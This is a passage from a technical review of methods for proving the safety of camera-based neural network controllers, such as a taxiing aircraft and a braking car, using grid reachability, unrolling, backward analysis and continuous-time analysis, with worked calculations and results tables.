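The box of next states runs from 0.65 to 0.90 m and from 4.83° to 6.31°. It overlaps three columns of cells (boundaries at 0.52, 0.69, 0.86 and 1.03 m) and four rows (boundaries at 4.69°, 5.16°, 5.63°, 6.09° and 6.56°), so the cell has 3 × 4 = 12 successors.

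Cai and colleagues show a cell with 18 successors. If these also form three columns, they fill six rows, so the steering range must be between about 1.4° and 2.3° wide. The one-degree range assumed above may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

Once the successors of every cell are known, the neural networks are no longer needed. The 16,384 cells form a graph, with arrows from each cell to the cells that may follow it, and both questions become questions about paths in this graph.

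### Working backwards from the edge

To find out which starting cells are safe, the calculation begins at the end. It marks every cell that contains a position more than 10 m from the centreline. Next it marks every cell with at least one marked successor, and it repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If U is the set of cells marked at the start,

A₀ = U

A_{k+1} = A_k together with every cell c for which succ(c) contains a cell of A_k.

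The process must end, because each round either adds a cell or stops, and the number of cells is finite. An aircraft at a heading error of 30° can move up to 2.5 m sideways in a second, and the grid ends one metre beyond the runway's edge, so a box can extend beyond the grid. The proof has to treat such a box as unsafe, because the graph contains no information about states outside the grid.

This procedure is a special case of one in Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. They studied a system for avoiding mid-air collisions, where the motion of both aircraft is partly random. Instead of a mark, each cell has an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state:

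Pr(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′ | c, a) Pr(c′).

A(c) contains the actions the network might choose somewhere in the cell, T(c′ | c, a) is the probability of moving to cell c′ after action a, and the sum runs over all cells c′. The calculation starts with 1 for the unsafe cells and 0 for the others, then updates the values until they settle. If one random outcome could land in several cells, its whole probability goes to the cell with the highest value. The model of the taxiing aircraft contains no random motion, so each value remains either 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to

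V(c) = max over c′ in succ(c) of V(c′),

which is the marking procedure again.

The collision-avoidance paper warns that the method will not scale to controllers that read images, which is the obstacle that the generator removes.

Cells that remain unmarked at the end are proved safe for all time. None of them has a marked successor, so every path from an unmarked cell leads only to other unmarked cells. The unmarked cells therefore form an invariant set, which is a set of states that the loop cannot leave once it is inside.

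If the calculation covers only whole seconds, it can miss a brief excursion between them. An aircraft near the edge may start a second pointing slightly outwards, end it pointing slightly inwards, and be furthest out in between. With perfect estimates, the steering rule turns an aircraft at the edge by about 9.5° during that second, and its path bulges outwards by about 10 cm. Bounding the 19 intermediate updates too would fix this with almost no extra computation, because the networks run only once per second.

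### Following a starting region forwards

The second question concerns where the aircraft ends up, and for this the calculation runs in the direction of time. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had used the same method for controllers without a camera. It starts with all cells that overlap a chosen region and replaces them, step by step, with their successors:

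R₀ = all cells that overlap the starting region

R_{t+1} = the union of succ(c) over all c in R_t.

The calculation stops when a set equals the one before it. If R₁₇ equals R₁₆, for example, then every later set also equals R₁₆, because each set depends only on the previous one. A finite calculation therefore covers unlimited time. The final set is invariant, and every run from the starting region is inside it from second 16 onwards.

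If R_{t+1} lies inside R_t, all later states stay within R_t, even if the two sets are not equal. R_{t+2} then lies inside R_{t+1}, because a subset of cells cannot have successors that the full set lacks, and the same argument applies to every later step.

The sets may also fail to settle. There are only finitely many collections of cells, so the sequence must eventually repeat, but it might cycle through several sets. Julian and Kochenderfer recommend checking for such cycles. If every set in the cycle is safe, every later state is safe too, since it must lie in one of them. In their experiments, all the sequences settled, including one on a grid of 653,600 cells.

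### What the proof established for the taxiing aircraft

The backward calculation left a large set of cells unmarked, and Katz and colleagues could guarantee that the surrogate system never leaves the runway if it starts in any of those cells. In the marked cells, the aircraft is near an edge of the runway and pointing outwards.

This controller cannot keep the aircraft on the runway from some of these cells. With perfect estimates and a new steering angle each second, an aircraft pointing 10° outwards moves another 0.4 m towards the edge before it turns back. The distance is about 1.2 m at 20° and about 2.2 m at 30°. An aircraft that starts with less room than this goes off the runway. Such states, counted on both sides, make up 4% to 5% of the part of the grid that lies on the runway. The marked region would be roughly this size even with perfect perception and exact bounds. Perception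 errors and loose bounds can enlarge it.

The forward calculation started with the set of all positions from −10 to 10 m and all heading errors from −10° to 10°. Katz and colleagues found that this set shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. This timing is plausible because, with perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 10 m from the centreline and parallel to the runway would be about 1.7 m from the centreline after 10 seconds and 0.24 m after 16.

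The starting region contains some states from which this controller would leave the runway even with perfect estimates, such as a position of 9.9 m with a heading error of 10° outwards. The forward result therefore shows that all aircraft starting in the region end up near the centreline, but not that they all stay on the runway on the way there. The extra metre of grid on each side leaves room for those that cross the edge. With perfect estimates, an aircraft starting at 10 m and 10° outwards reaches about 10.4 m and then comes back. Only the backward calculation separates the starting states that are safe throughout from those that may not be.

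When Cai and colleagues reran the method with the same grid, starting region and latent box, the set took 22 seconds to settle instead of 16. Neither group explains the difference. One possible cause is a different time step, which would change the successors of every cell; Katz and colleagues do not give their value of Δt. The final set in the rerun contained 661 cells, about an eighth of the 5,192 that the starting region overlaps, and later methods made it smaller.

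"For all later time" extends the claim beyond the 200-metre stretch of runway that supplied the training images. At 5 m/s the aircraft covers 80 m in 16 seconds and leaves that stretch after at most 40 seconds. The proof about the surrogate system still holds after that, because the latent box stays the same, but the generated images then represent tarmac that was not in the training data.

### What an inconclusive cell means

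*Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) labels the marked cells "potentially unsafe". Two cells with heading errors around 10° show why "potentially" is necessary. For both, we again assume a steering range one degree wide, centred near the angle that perfect estimates would give.

In the cell between 9.80 and 9.97 m, even the lowest corner is at 10.14 m a second later. Every state in the cell leads off the runway, so the cell is correctly marked unsafe. The cell between 9.45 and 9.63 m leads to a box from 9.81 to 10.06 m, which touches an unsafe cell, so the calculation marks the starting cell unsafe too. With perfect estimates, an aircraft starting at 9.50 m would get no further than about 9.90 m, but it is still marked unsafe because a few other states in the same cell are worse placed.

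Such marks can spread, because any cell with an arrow to the second cell also receives a mark, even if none of its states could reach the part of the second cell from which the aircraft crosses the edge.

In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, a whole proof failed in this way. They doubled the width and height of the cells and started from positions up to 9 m off the centreline. After three seconds, the original method could no longer rule out that the aircraft would leave the runway. A tighter method, with the same coarse grid and controller, proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. Julian and Kochenderfer met the same ambiguity in the collision-avoidance system. They could still prove that the aircraft stay apart when the pilot's acceleration deviated by up to 5 ft/s² from its expected value. At 6 ft/s², a near-collision became reachable in the calculation, which they note might be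 due to loose bounds.

A mark also doesn't indicate likelihood. An aircraft might reach the edge only if an unusual latent value pushed the steering angle to the same end of its range at every step, but the calculation treats this sequence like any other. A probabilistic version could account for how unlikely the sequence is, but it would need a trustworthy distribution for the latent variables, including how their values at one second depend on those at the previous second.

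### What simulations add

Katz and colleagues also simulated the closed loop, both with generated images and with true images from X-Plane. The two kinds of simulation test different parts of the argument.

Runs with generated images follow the surrogate system, so each run must stay inside the reachable sets as long as the latent values stay in their box. A single run outside the sets would mean there is a mistake in the proof or the software. Simulation can also settle some inconclusive cells, because a run that leaves the runway shows that the surrogate system is unsafe from the cell where it started. If many runs from an inconclusive cell stay on the runway, loose bounds may be the reason the proof failed there, though no number of runs can prove this. Cai and colleagues also used simulations to judge how loose the sets are, and found that the original method's sets extend well beyond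 the simulated states.

The proof does not guarantee that a run with real images will stay inside the reachable sets. If a run left them, some real frame would have produced an output from the perception network that no generated image for that state had produced, and the generator would be missing something that affects steering. Runs that stay inside are encouraging, but they test only the frames that occurred.

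## Why the reachable sets grow too large and how they are tightened

The reachable sets in the taxiing proof are too large even though the steering ranges are practically exact. Cai and colleagues identify two causes. One-step error arises within a control period because the calculation treats the state and the action as unrelated. Multi-step error arises between periods because the calculation rounds each set of next states up to whole cells before it continues.

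### Losing the link between state and action

In the same taxiing cell, with p between 0 and 0.17 m and θ between 9.84° and 10.31°, but now with perfect estimates, the steering rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ gives angles from −4.67° to −4.33°. To find the largest heading error one second later, the original method combines the largest heading error in the cell with the weakest correction, −4.33°. No state in the cell has both, because the weakest correction occurs at the smallest heading error. To find the smallest heading error one second later, the method combines the smallest heading error in the cell with the strongest correction, −4.67°, which also never occur together. The computed headings therefore run from 5.17° to 5.97°, a width of 0.80°.

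At 5 m/s with 5 m between the wheels, the heading changes by about φ in one second, so the true result is close to

θ′ ≈ θ + φ = 0.56θ − 0.74p.

Across the cell, the true headings at the end of this second range from 5.38° to 5.77°. Their spread shrinks from 0.47°, the height of the cell, to 0.39°, while the computed spread grows. The calculation omits part of the controller's stabilising effect, which a proof of convergence depends on.

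Enclosing the next states in a box adds to the error. The true next states form a slanted, slightly curved patch, and the smallest box around it includes corners that no run reaches.

### Rounding up to whole cells

Rounding enlarges the reachable sets most when the vehicle moves much less than one cell per step. In the braking problem, Cai and colleagues use 20 decisions a second and a 100 by 100 grid whose cells each span 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s.

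The cell with the greatest distances and lowest speeds covers 59.4 to 60 m from the obstacle and 0 to 0.3 m/s. A car at 0.3 m/s moves 0.015 m in one step, so from 59.4 m it reaches 59.385 m, just inside the neighbouring cell. The calculation then adds that whole cell to the reachable set. Because the added cell extends to 58.8 m, the next step starts from there and reaches the cell beyond.

Without braking, the highest speed falls only from 0.3 to 0.17 m/s in one step, which is still in the bottom row of cells, so rounding raises it back to 0.3 m/s. The reachable set advances by one cell every 0.05 seconds, which is equivalent to 12 m/s even though the car's speed is at most 0.3 m/s, and it reaches the obstacle after 100 steps. A real car obeying these equations would stop within three steps, after moving less than 3 cm.

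One-step analysis proved none of the 10,000 cells safe, even after Cai and colleagues had removed most of the one-step error. This is because a step changes the speed by at most 0.4 m/s, so every set of cars that slows to a stop passes through the bottom row of the grid. If the calculation can't rule out a collision from there, the "possibly unsafe" marks spread back to all the other cells.

Rounding to whole cells enlarges the taxiing aircraft's reachable set less because its controller acts once a second. At a heading error of 10°, the aircraft drifts sideways about four or five cell widths between roundings, so an extra cell at the edge is a smaller fraction of the movement.

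A finer grid would reduce the rounding but would soon become too large. The grid would need 238 rows for the highest speed to fall by a full row in every step, even without braking. A car starting at 30 m/s might then go through 238 roundings, each adding as much as one cell of distance. Keeping the added distance below 1 m would require cells about 4 mm wide, which means about 3.4 million cells in total.

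### Adding the dynamics to the network

Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by composing the generator, the controller and the dynamics into one function from the current state to the next. The verifier then bounds the next state directly instead of the action. In the taxiing example, θ affects θ + φ both directly and through φ, and the verifier can account for the partial cancellation between these two effects, which is like the cancellation of the light in the two-pixel camera.

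The simplest way to do this is to attach the dynamics to the network as a final layer. This works for braking, whose dynamics are linear, but it failed for taxiing. The verifier α,β-CROWN supports the tangent function, but its loose initial bounds on the steering angle extended beyond 90°, where the tangent is unbounded. This gave an infinite result, and later steps did not make it finite.

For the aircraft, they used star sets instead. The tool nnenum splits the input set until the ReLU network is linear on each piece, and returns the possible steering angles together with the states that produce them. A linear approximation of the dynamics then moves each piece forward, with an added margin for the approximation error. For the crosstrack position, one update contributes an error of at most

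½ vΔt |sin θ| (θ − θ*)²,

where θ* is the heading around which the approximation is made. In the example cell this comes to less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so the added margin costs almost nothing.

Applied to a single cell, composition reduced the number of successors from 18 to 13.

### Joining several steps into one network

Composition still rounds after every control period. To round less often, Cai and colleagues unroll the loop: they chain m copies of the generator, controller and dynamics and treat the chain as one large network from the state now to the state m periods later. For two periods,

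s(t+2) = F( F( s(t), z(t) ), z(t+1) ),

where F is one composed turn of the loop. The calculation rounds only the final result. It no longer fills whole cells in between and starts again from their outer edges.

Chaining steps together adds inputs, because each copy of the generator receives its own latent values. The taxiing network grows from four inputs to six with two steps, and the braking network grows from six to 14 with three. The verifier also has to bound the shorter chains, because a car could hit the obstacle after one step and the two-step result alone would not show it.

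For the same single taxiing cell, the original method reached 55 cells after two seconds. Composition reduced this to 40, and composition with two-step unrolling to 25. The gain persists when the calculation runs until the set settles, starting from the whole width of the runway:

| Method | Settles after | Cells in the final set | Hours of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 22 s | 661 | not reported |
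| Composition, one step | 22 s | 383 | 51 |
| Composition, two steps | 26 s | 240 | 3,955 |

The original reachable set is 175% larger than the smallest one. Most of the reduction takes little computation. The second step removes another 143 cells but takes 77 times as long, because exact analysis of a network twice as deep splits the input set into far more pieces.

All three sets are small enough to show that the aircraft settles near the centreline, so the extra precision does not change the result for this controller, but it does when the problem is slightly harder. With a less-trained perception network, the original method could no longer prove after 15 seconds that the aircraft stays on the runway, while both improved methods could. On the coarser grid mentioned earlier, composition alone also failed, and only the two-step version succeeded.

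### Why a slower controller was easier to verify

For braking, Cai and colleagues could prove cells safe only when they unrolled more than one step. Simulations with 5,000 random starting points per cell found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Of the rest, they proved none safe with one step, 384 with two and 2,669 with three, which left 3,868 undecided. A longer chain was too slow to verify.

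In the next experiment, the controller acted less often. The number of cells still undecided after three-step analysis fell from 3,868 to 740 at 10 decisions a second, and to 348 at five. But the car also became slightly less safe, with simulated collisions from 58 more cells at 10 decisions a second and from 154 more at five.

Arranging all nine results by the time between roundings, which is the control period multiplied by the number of unrolled steps, makes the reason clear:

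| Time between roundings | Decisions per second | Steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

(An appendix table in the paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions a second. The assignment here follows the main text, and only this assignment fits the percentages given there.)

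Two steps at 20 decisions a second give almost the same result as one step at 10, and two steps at 10 almost the same as one at five. What matters is how far the car's state moves before the next rounding. To leave its row of cells for certain, the car must lose 0.3 m/s in the time τ between roundings:

τ (2.53 + 5.40u) > 0.3.

With τ = 0.05 s, this requires a braking command u above 0.64. With τ = 0.10 s, u need only exceed 0.09, and with τ = 0.15 s the condition holds without any braking. From then on the computed speed must fall with every rounding, so each computed run eventually stops. Rounding still adds error to the distance. A car slowing from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² takes two seconds to stop, and in that time three-step analysis at 20 decisions a second rounds about 13 times. Each rounding can add as much as 0.6 m, for a total of almost 8 m.

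Results from the colour version support the same explanation. Its networks are much larger and have attention layers, yet at 10 decisions a second it had 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells proved safe with one, two and three steps, compared with 390, 2,892 and 5,739 for the grey version. Such different systems would be unlikely to give such similar results if loose bounds on the networks were the main obstacle. The larger networks mainly increased the computing time, which was about 3,600 hours for three steps, compared with 374 for the grey version.

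The result shows that most of the cells left undecided at 20 decisions a second are undecided because of the grid. It is more useful as a diagnosis than as a design method, since slowing a controller down to make its proof succeed would be a poor way to build a car.

### Unrolling only where it matters

A reachable set can be very loose without harming the proof, as long as it contains no unsafe state. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) uses this to decide when to unroll. Its method computes boxes one step at a time, which is fast, until a box touches an obstacle. It then goes back several steps and recomputes that box with a single unrolled calculation.

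One test used a robot that steers around two round obstacles for 52 steps, with a controller that reads the state directly. The method proved the robot safe in 9 seconds. Splitting the starting region into 648 boxes also worked but took nine minutes and all 32 GB of the computer's memory. Unrolling all the way from the start ran out of memory, and unrolling on a fixed schedule took about 10 seconds but failed to prove safety.

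Even without a grid, these boxes overestimate the reachable set by more at each step, because each one encloses the results of a box that was already too large. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect. It is usually milder than the error from rounding to grid cells, because the edges of each box are not moved out to cell boundaries.

### A procedure that decides every braking cell

Akinwande and colleagues apply several kinds of analysis to each braking cell, starting with the one that needs the least computation. They use the same grid of 10,000 cells as Cai and colleagues and, for the grey version, the same GAN and controller, with the controller making 20 decisions a second.

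Before the verifier attempts a proof for a cell, a falsification step simulates 5,000 runs from random starting states and latent values in that cell, then does a more targeted search. If any run hits the obstacle and does so again in higher-precision arithmetic, the whole cell counts as unsafe, and the verifier skips it to save time.

Forward analysis follows the remaining cells one at a time. After each step it computes a box of possible states and never rounds that box to the grid, which removes the multi-step error that made one-step analysis fail. A run succeeds as soon as the highest possible speed is zero or less, and fails if the lowest possible distance reaches zero first. Each run takes at most 238 steps, or just under 12 seconds.

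This method must compute the whole run separately for each starting cell, whereas the grid method computes a cell's successors once and reuses them for every path through that cell. It also needs a time by which the run is over. Braking has one, but taxiing does not, and a proof for all later time would still need a set that the aircraft cannot leave.

If the box becomes too loose, the procedure adjusts the slopes of the lines that enclose the ReLU units and splits the cell into smaller ones. The bounding step builds on *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which treats the entire run as one computation graph and lets the search split a ReLU unit or a state variable at an intermediate time. It also encloses nonlinear dynamics between flat surfaces so that the verifier can handle them together with the network. Braking does not need this enclosure because its dynamics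 are already linear.

The procedure then tries unrolling, which it calls symbolic analysis, and finally backward analysis.

### Working from both ends

Backward analysis starts with a collision and asks which earlier states could have led to it. Combined with forward analysis, it can prove safety without following the car until it stops. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, set out the argument for controllers that read the state directly. Suppose that forward analysis covers the first F steps and backward analysis the remaining B. Let R_t be the forward set at step t, A the unsafe states, and P_k the set of all states from which the loop might be in A after k steps. The system is safe over all F + B steps if

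R_t ∩ A = ∅ for every t from 0 to F, and

R_F ∩ (P_0 ∪ P_1 ∪ … ∪ P_B) = ∅.

The first condition rules out a collision by step F. A later collision would require the state at step F to lie in both R_F and one of the sets P_k, which the second condition rules out. The argument still holds if the sets are too large, because enlarging them can create overlaps but not remove them.

The method finds P_k by searching forward over a box of candidate states, because it cannot simply run the neural network in reverse. For each variable, it finds the smallest and largest value for which the next state could still land in the target. These values define a smaller box, and the method repeats the search inside it. The network's bounds are tighter over the smaller box, so the box may shrink further.

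An example suggests why this helps with braking. Suppose that after some steps the forward box contains distances from 10 to 16 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, and that the controller commands u = 0.9 at 10 m but only 0.2 at 16 m. A box does not record which command goes with which distance, so forward analysis must include a car at 10 m braking with u = 0.2. That car would need 13.9 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the proof would fail. Backward analysis considers only states from which a collision is possible. Those are close to the obstacle, where the command is 0.9 and the car stops in 6.8 m.

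Akinwande and colleagues give a more general reason: forward bounds loosen as the set grows over a long run, while the backward calculation is tighter for some problems. In their braking experiments, backward analysis takes over at the last step that forward analysis reached.

### Which analysis did the work

The grey version has no undecided cells left. The colour version uses the convolutional perception network and the generator that takes the sun's altitude as an input.

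| | Grey version, GAN | Colour version, sun's altitude as latent |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved safe after adjusting slopes and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Proved safe by unrolling | 3 | 0 |
| Proved safe by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| **Proved safe in total** | **6,536** | **4,677** |
| Collision found | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
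| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Backward analysis completed the proofs for 58% of the safe cells in the grey version and 90% in the colour version. It starts from a forward set, so these proofs needed both forward and backward analysis, and the percentages don't measure how many cells backward analysis could prove safe alone.

Unrolling settled only three cells for Akinwande and colleagues, although it was the main source of progress for Cai and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues have not determined why. One likely reason is that the two groups used it against different errors. On a grid, unrolling removes roundings, which were the main problem. A forward analysis that never rounds leaves much less error for unrolling to remove.

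The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved safe took less than 10 GPU-hours, about 13 seconds each. The 3,868 previously undecided cells took nearly all the remaining time, about 1,030 hours, or roughly 16 minutes each. All but one of these turned out to be safe, so the earlier uncertainty was almost entirely due to the method rather than the controller.

Even when every cell in the grid is decided, individual starting states may not be. Each of the 3,464 unsafe cells contains at least one start that ends in a collision, but may also contain safe ones. According to the braking equations, about 3,300 of these cells include a start from which even full braking comes too late, so no controller could make them safe. This controller adds only around 150 unsafe cells. These results hold only for the narrow latent range of ±0.01.

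The colour result is the stronger of the two in that it covers the full range of sun altitudes, but it is unfinished. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of its 1,825 undecided cells, and the procedure had failed to decide the other three. The remaining cells are probably harder than average. In the grey version, the first 80% of the grid took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% took 880. If the colour version follows the same pattern, it would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

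### Choosing which variable to split

Dividing a cell evenly along every variable is practical with two state variables. With four, halving each variable turns one cell into 16, and most of the new cells may be no easier to verify than the original. Geng and colleagues therefore split one variable at a time, choosing it based on why the cell is undecided.

A mixed cell contains some starting states that satisfy the property and some that violate it. Tighter bounds cannot give a single verdict for the whole cell, so the cut should separate the two groups. In a loose cell, the starting states either all satisfy the property or all violate it, but the bounds are too wide to show which, so the cut should tighten them as much as possible.

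To tell mixed cells from loose ones, the method simulates 1,000 runs and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between sampled values, to the robustness of each run. If the predicted robustness changes sign within an undecided cell, the method treats the cell as mixed and splits it along the variable that changes the prediction most. It treats every other undecided cell as loose.

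For a loose cell, the method tries a cut along each variable i in turn. It simulates one run from the centre of each half and adds up the differences between their actions:

S_i = Σ | C(g(s_t⁽¹⁾)) − C(g(s_t⁽²⁾)) |, summed over t = 0, …, T − 1.

Here s_t⁽¹⁾ and s_t⁽²⁾ are the states of the two runs at step t, and g is the deterministic generator. The method then cuts along the variable with the largest score. A large score means the halves lead to different actions, so separating them should narrow the range of actions the verifier has to allow in each half.

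Summing over the whole run matters for variables that don't show in the image, such as the brake strength and basic deceleration in the larger braking problem. Suppose two runs start at the same distance and speed but with brake strengths of 8.5 and 9.5 m/s². Their first images and first actions are identical. If the controller brakes at half strength, the speeds differ by 0.05 m/s after one step of 0.1 seconds, and the distances differ by 5 mm after two. From then on the generator receives different inputs, and the difference keeps growing. A rule based only on the current action gives these variables a score of zero and never splits them, however much they widen the later sets.

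Geng and colleagues compared the rules using the same verifier and a fixed time limit of 400 seconds for two variables and 800 for four. The table shows the percentage of the starting region still undecided at the end.

| Split along | CartPole, four variables | Braking, four variables | Pendulum, two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variable at once | 21.88 | 80.55 | 20.44 |
| The widest variable | 17.94 | 76.39 | 12.64 |
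| The variable that most affects the predicted robustness | 63.36 | 60.96 | 4.29 |
| The variable that most affects the current action | 86.11 | 83.25 | 7.85 |
| The variable with the largest S_i, for loose cells | 8.18 | 55.55 | 4.31 |

The new rule's advantage is clearest on CartPole. The property limits the pole's angle, which hardly depends on the cart's velocity, and the velocity isn't visible in a single image. But the velocity determines where the cart appears in later images, and so which actions the controller takes. The rule based on predicted robustness made only 6% of its cuts along the velocity dimension, compared with 34% for the new rule, and left most of the region undecided.

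The new rule helps less with two variables. On Pendulum it tied with the rule based on predicted robustness, and on MountainCar every rule left about 1% undecided.

The braking result is better than that of any other rule but still leaves more than half the region unresolved. The region is small, covering distances from 6 to 8 m and speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s, about the area of four or five cells in the grid of Cai and colleagues. Uncertainty about the brakes makes it difficult to verify. The method can cut each variable into as many as 64 parts, giving up to almost 17 million cells, but the time limit allowed only about 13,000 verifier calls. Choosing good cuts only delays the exponential growth in the number of cells.

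The simulations and the Gaussian process only decide which cells to examine and where to cut them. Every verdict comes from the verifier's bounds, so a bad choice of cell or cut cannot produce a false proof, though it can waste time.

### Control in continuous time

Faster control normally keeps a vehicle closer to its intended path. On a grid it also means more frequent rounding, and the proof gets worse as the controller gets better. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this for the taxiing aircraft, again with 128 by 128 cells:

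| Steering updates per second | Cells proved to keep the aircraft on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

At 100 updates a second, an aircraft with a heading error of 10° moves less than 1 cm sideways between roundings, but each cell is 17 cm wide. The same mismatch occurs in the bottom row of the braking problem, but here it occurs across the whole runway.

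The continuous result avoids the problem by separating the rounding from the control. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues let the steering angle respond to the state at every instant, so the equations of motion become

dp/dt = v sin θ and dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ.

One way to tighten the reachable sets is to replace the generator and controller in each cell with a local linear model, φ = a·s + b + w, where s is the state and w may take any value in an interval that covers the model's error. A standard tool for differential equations can then follow the set through a whole time step and round it only at the end. Because φ remains a function of the state throughout the step, the model preserves most of the link between the two that the original method loses. The tool also encloses the states at every moment between updates, so the analysis detects any departure from the runway during that time.

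The linear model has to be valid wherever the aircraft may go during the time step, not just in the starting cell. The researchers estimate this area from simulated runs and enlarge it. They then compute the reachable set. If it extends outside the area, they enlarge the area again and repeat the calculation.

The weak point is the interval for w. It is estimated by comparing the linear model with the networks' outputs, but a proof requires a guarantee that the difference never leaves the interval. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could not determine whether this holds for about 80% of the cells, even with up to 12 hours per query for α,β-CROWN. Most of the other cells passed, but a few had counterexamples that exceeded the allowed error by around 5%. Enlarging every interval by 10% reduced the verified share only from 84% to 83%, but the tools could not resolve most of the new queries either. The continuous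 figure remains a promising estimate rather than a proof until a verifier can resolve them.

The queries compare the network's output with a formula in its inputs, but most tools only accept a condition on the output, so the researchers had to route the inputs around the network to its last layer. The taxiing queries in the 2026 verification contest have much the same form, and most tools solved them easily, so current verifiers may handle more of these cells.

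Reachable sets still grow in continuous time when nothing resets them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports this for a four-rotor drone with no camera. Over five times the usual period, 42% of the continuous-time runs ended with sets of infinite volume. Splitting the drone's orientation variables reduced that share to 24%. Among the runs whose sets stayed finite, splitting also cut the median volume from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of the states found by dense sampling.

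Continuous steering is an idealisation, because real controllers read one image at a time and hold each command until the next, with small variations in timing. At 100 updates a second the difference is slight, but a proof for the real controller would have to bound it.

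## Whether lighting and other conditions may change at every step

Most proofs with generators allow lighting and other conditions to jump between steps. In the proof for the colour braking system, the latent variable can take any value in its box at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to overhead between two images taken a twentieth of a second apart. In reality, the sun's altitude changes by at most 0.05° during a 12-second braking run.

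### One latent value for the run or a new one at each step

Let F(s, z) be the next state of the surrogate system when the current state is s and the generator receives z. If conditions stay constant, the reachable set after t steps from a starting region S₀ is

R_t^fixed = { s(t) : s(0) in S₀, one z in Z, and s(k+1) = F(s(k), z) for all k < t }.

If conditions may change at every step, it is

R_t^varying = { s(t) : s(0) in S₀, z(0), …, z(t−1) in Z, and s(k+1) = F(s(k), z(k)) for all k < t }.

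When conditions may vary at every step, the permitted sequences include those that repeat the same z. A safety proof for varying conditions therefore also holds for constant ones, but an attempt to prove safety under varying conditions may fail where one for constant conditions would succeed. Any collision that is possible under constant conditions is also possible under varying ones, but a collision that requires conditions to change abruptly between steps may be impossible in reality.

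Whether z should stay constant during a run or change at every step depends on what it represents. The sun's altitude is practically constant during a run, but the shadows of trees can change from one image to the next. On the runway, the centreline dashes move through the picture as the aircraft rolls forward, and a constant z would leave out this movement. If z consists of free latent variables, their meaning may differ from state to state, so keeping z constant does not guarantee constant lighting.

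### What the published proofs allow

Cai and colleagues define the reachable set with a separate environment value for each step, so unrolling adds latent inputs for every copy of the generator. If conditions were held constant, all the copies could share one set of latent values, and the two-step taxiing network would have four inputs instead of six, and the three-step braking network six instead of 14. But the calculation would still allow conditions to change each time it rounded to whole cells and started a new chain.

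Ma and colleagues write the environment in their system equation without a time index, as if it stayed the same for the whole run. But their reachable sets allow any environment at each step, and the sets computed with the generator likewise allow any z at each step. Their worst-case sets therefore cover both constant and changing conditions.

Akinwande and colleagues hold the latent variables fixed within each simulated training drive but let them vary independently at every step in the proof. The 4,677 colour braking cells they proved safe are therefore also safe when the lighting stays constant.

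The 3,498 cells with collisions are harder to interpret because Akinwande and colleagues do not state whether the sun's position stays fixed during each simulated run of the colour system. But in about 3,300 of these cells, even full braking can come too late regardless of the light, so only about 200 of the collision results could depend on the sun changing position between steps.

### How much a varying error can cost

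None of these papers measures how much looser the varying version is. The estimate below is a new calculation for a simple linear loop, not a published result. Suppose that a vehicle's offset x from its intended path follows

x″ + 2ζω₀x′ + ω₀²x = ω₀²w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ W.

Here w is the perception error, as an offset in metres, and ω₀ sets how fast the loop responds. The damping ratio ζ, assumed to be between 0 and 1, determines how quickly swings about the path die out.

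Under a constant error, the vehicle settles at x = w, so its largest steady offset is W. To find the worst case under a varying error, consider how the vehicle responds to a single brief error. It swings to one side, then to the other, and so on. The areas under these successive half-swings are

1 + M, −M(1 + M), M²(1 + M), …, with M = exp( −πζ / √(1 − ζ²) ).

A constant error adds these areas with their signs, which gives 1. The worst varying error changes sign in time with the swings, like someone pushing a child on a swing, so that all the areas add up:

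(1 + M)(1 + M + M² + …) = (1 + M) / (1 − M).

This is the worst offset under a varying error divided by the worst offset under a constant one, both in steady state.

| Damping ratio ζ | Varying worst case / constant worst case |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.87 | 1.01 |

The last row corresponds to the taxiing aircraft. For small angles measured in degrees, and with steering that responds continuously, its equations become

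p′ = 5 (π/180) θ ≈ 0.0873θ

θ′ = φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

and combining them gives

p″ + 0.44p′ + 0.0646p = 0.

The natural frequency ω₀ is about 0.254 per second, so the damping ratio is ζ = 0.44 / (2 × 0.254) ≈ 0.87. Letting the perception error vary increases the worst steady offset by only about 1%.

Akinwande and colleagues list the heading error in radians alongside the same steering gains, but the steering rule only makes sense in degrees. Using radians would give ζ ≈ 0.11 and a ratio of 5.6, which would reverse the conclusion.

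The benchmark holds the steering angle for a second between updates. Repeating the calculation with this hold gives an effective damping ratio of about 0.90 and a ratio of about 1.00, so the hold doesn't change the result.

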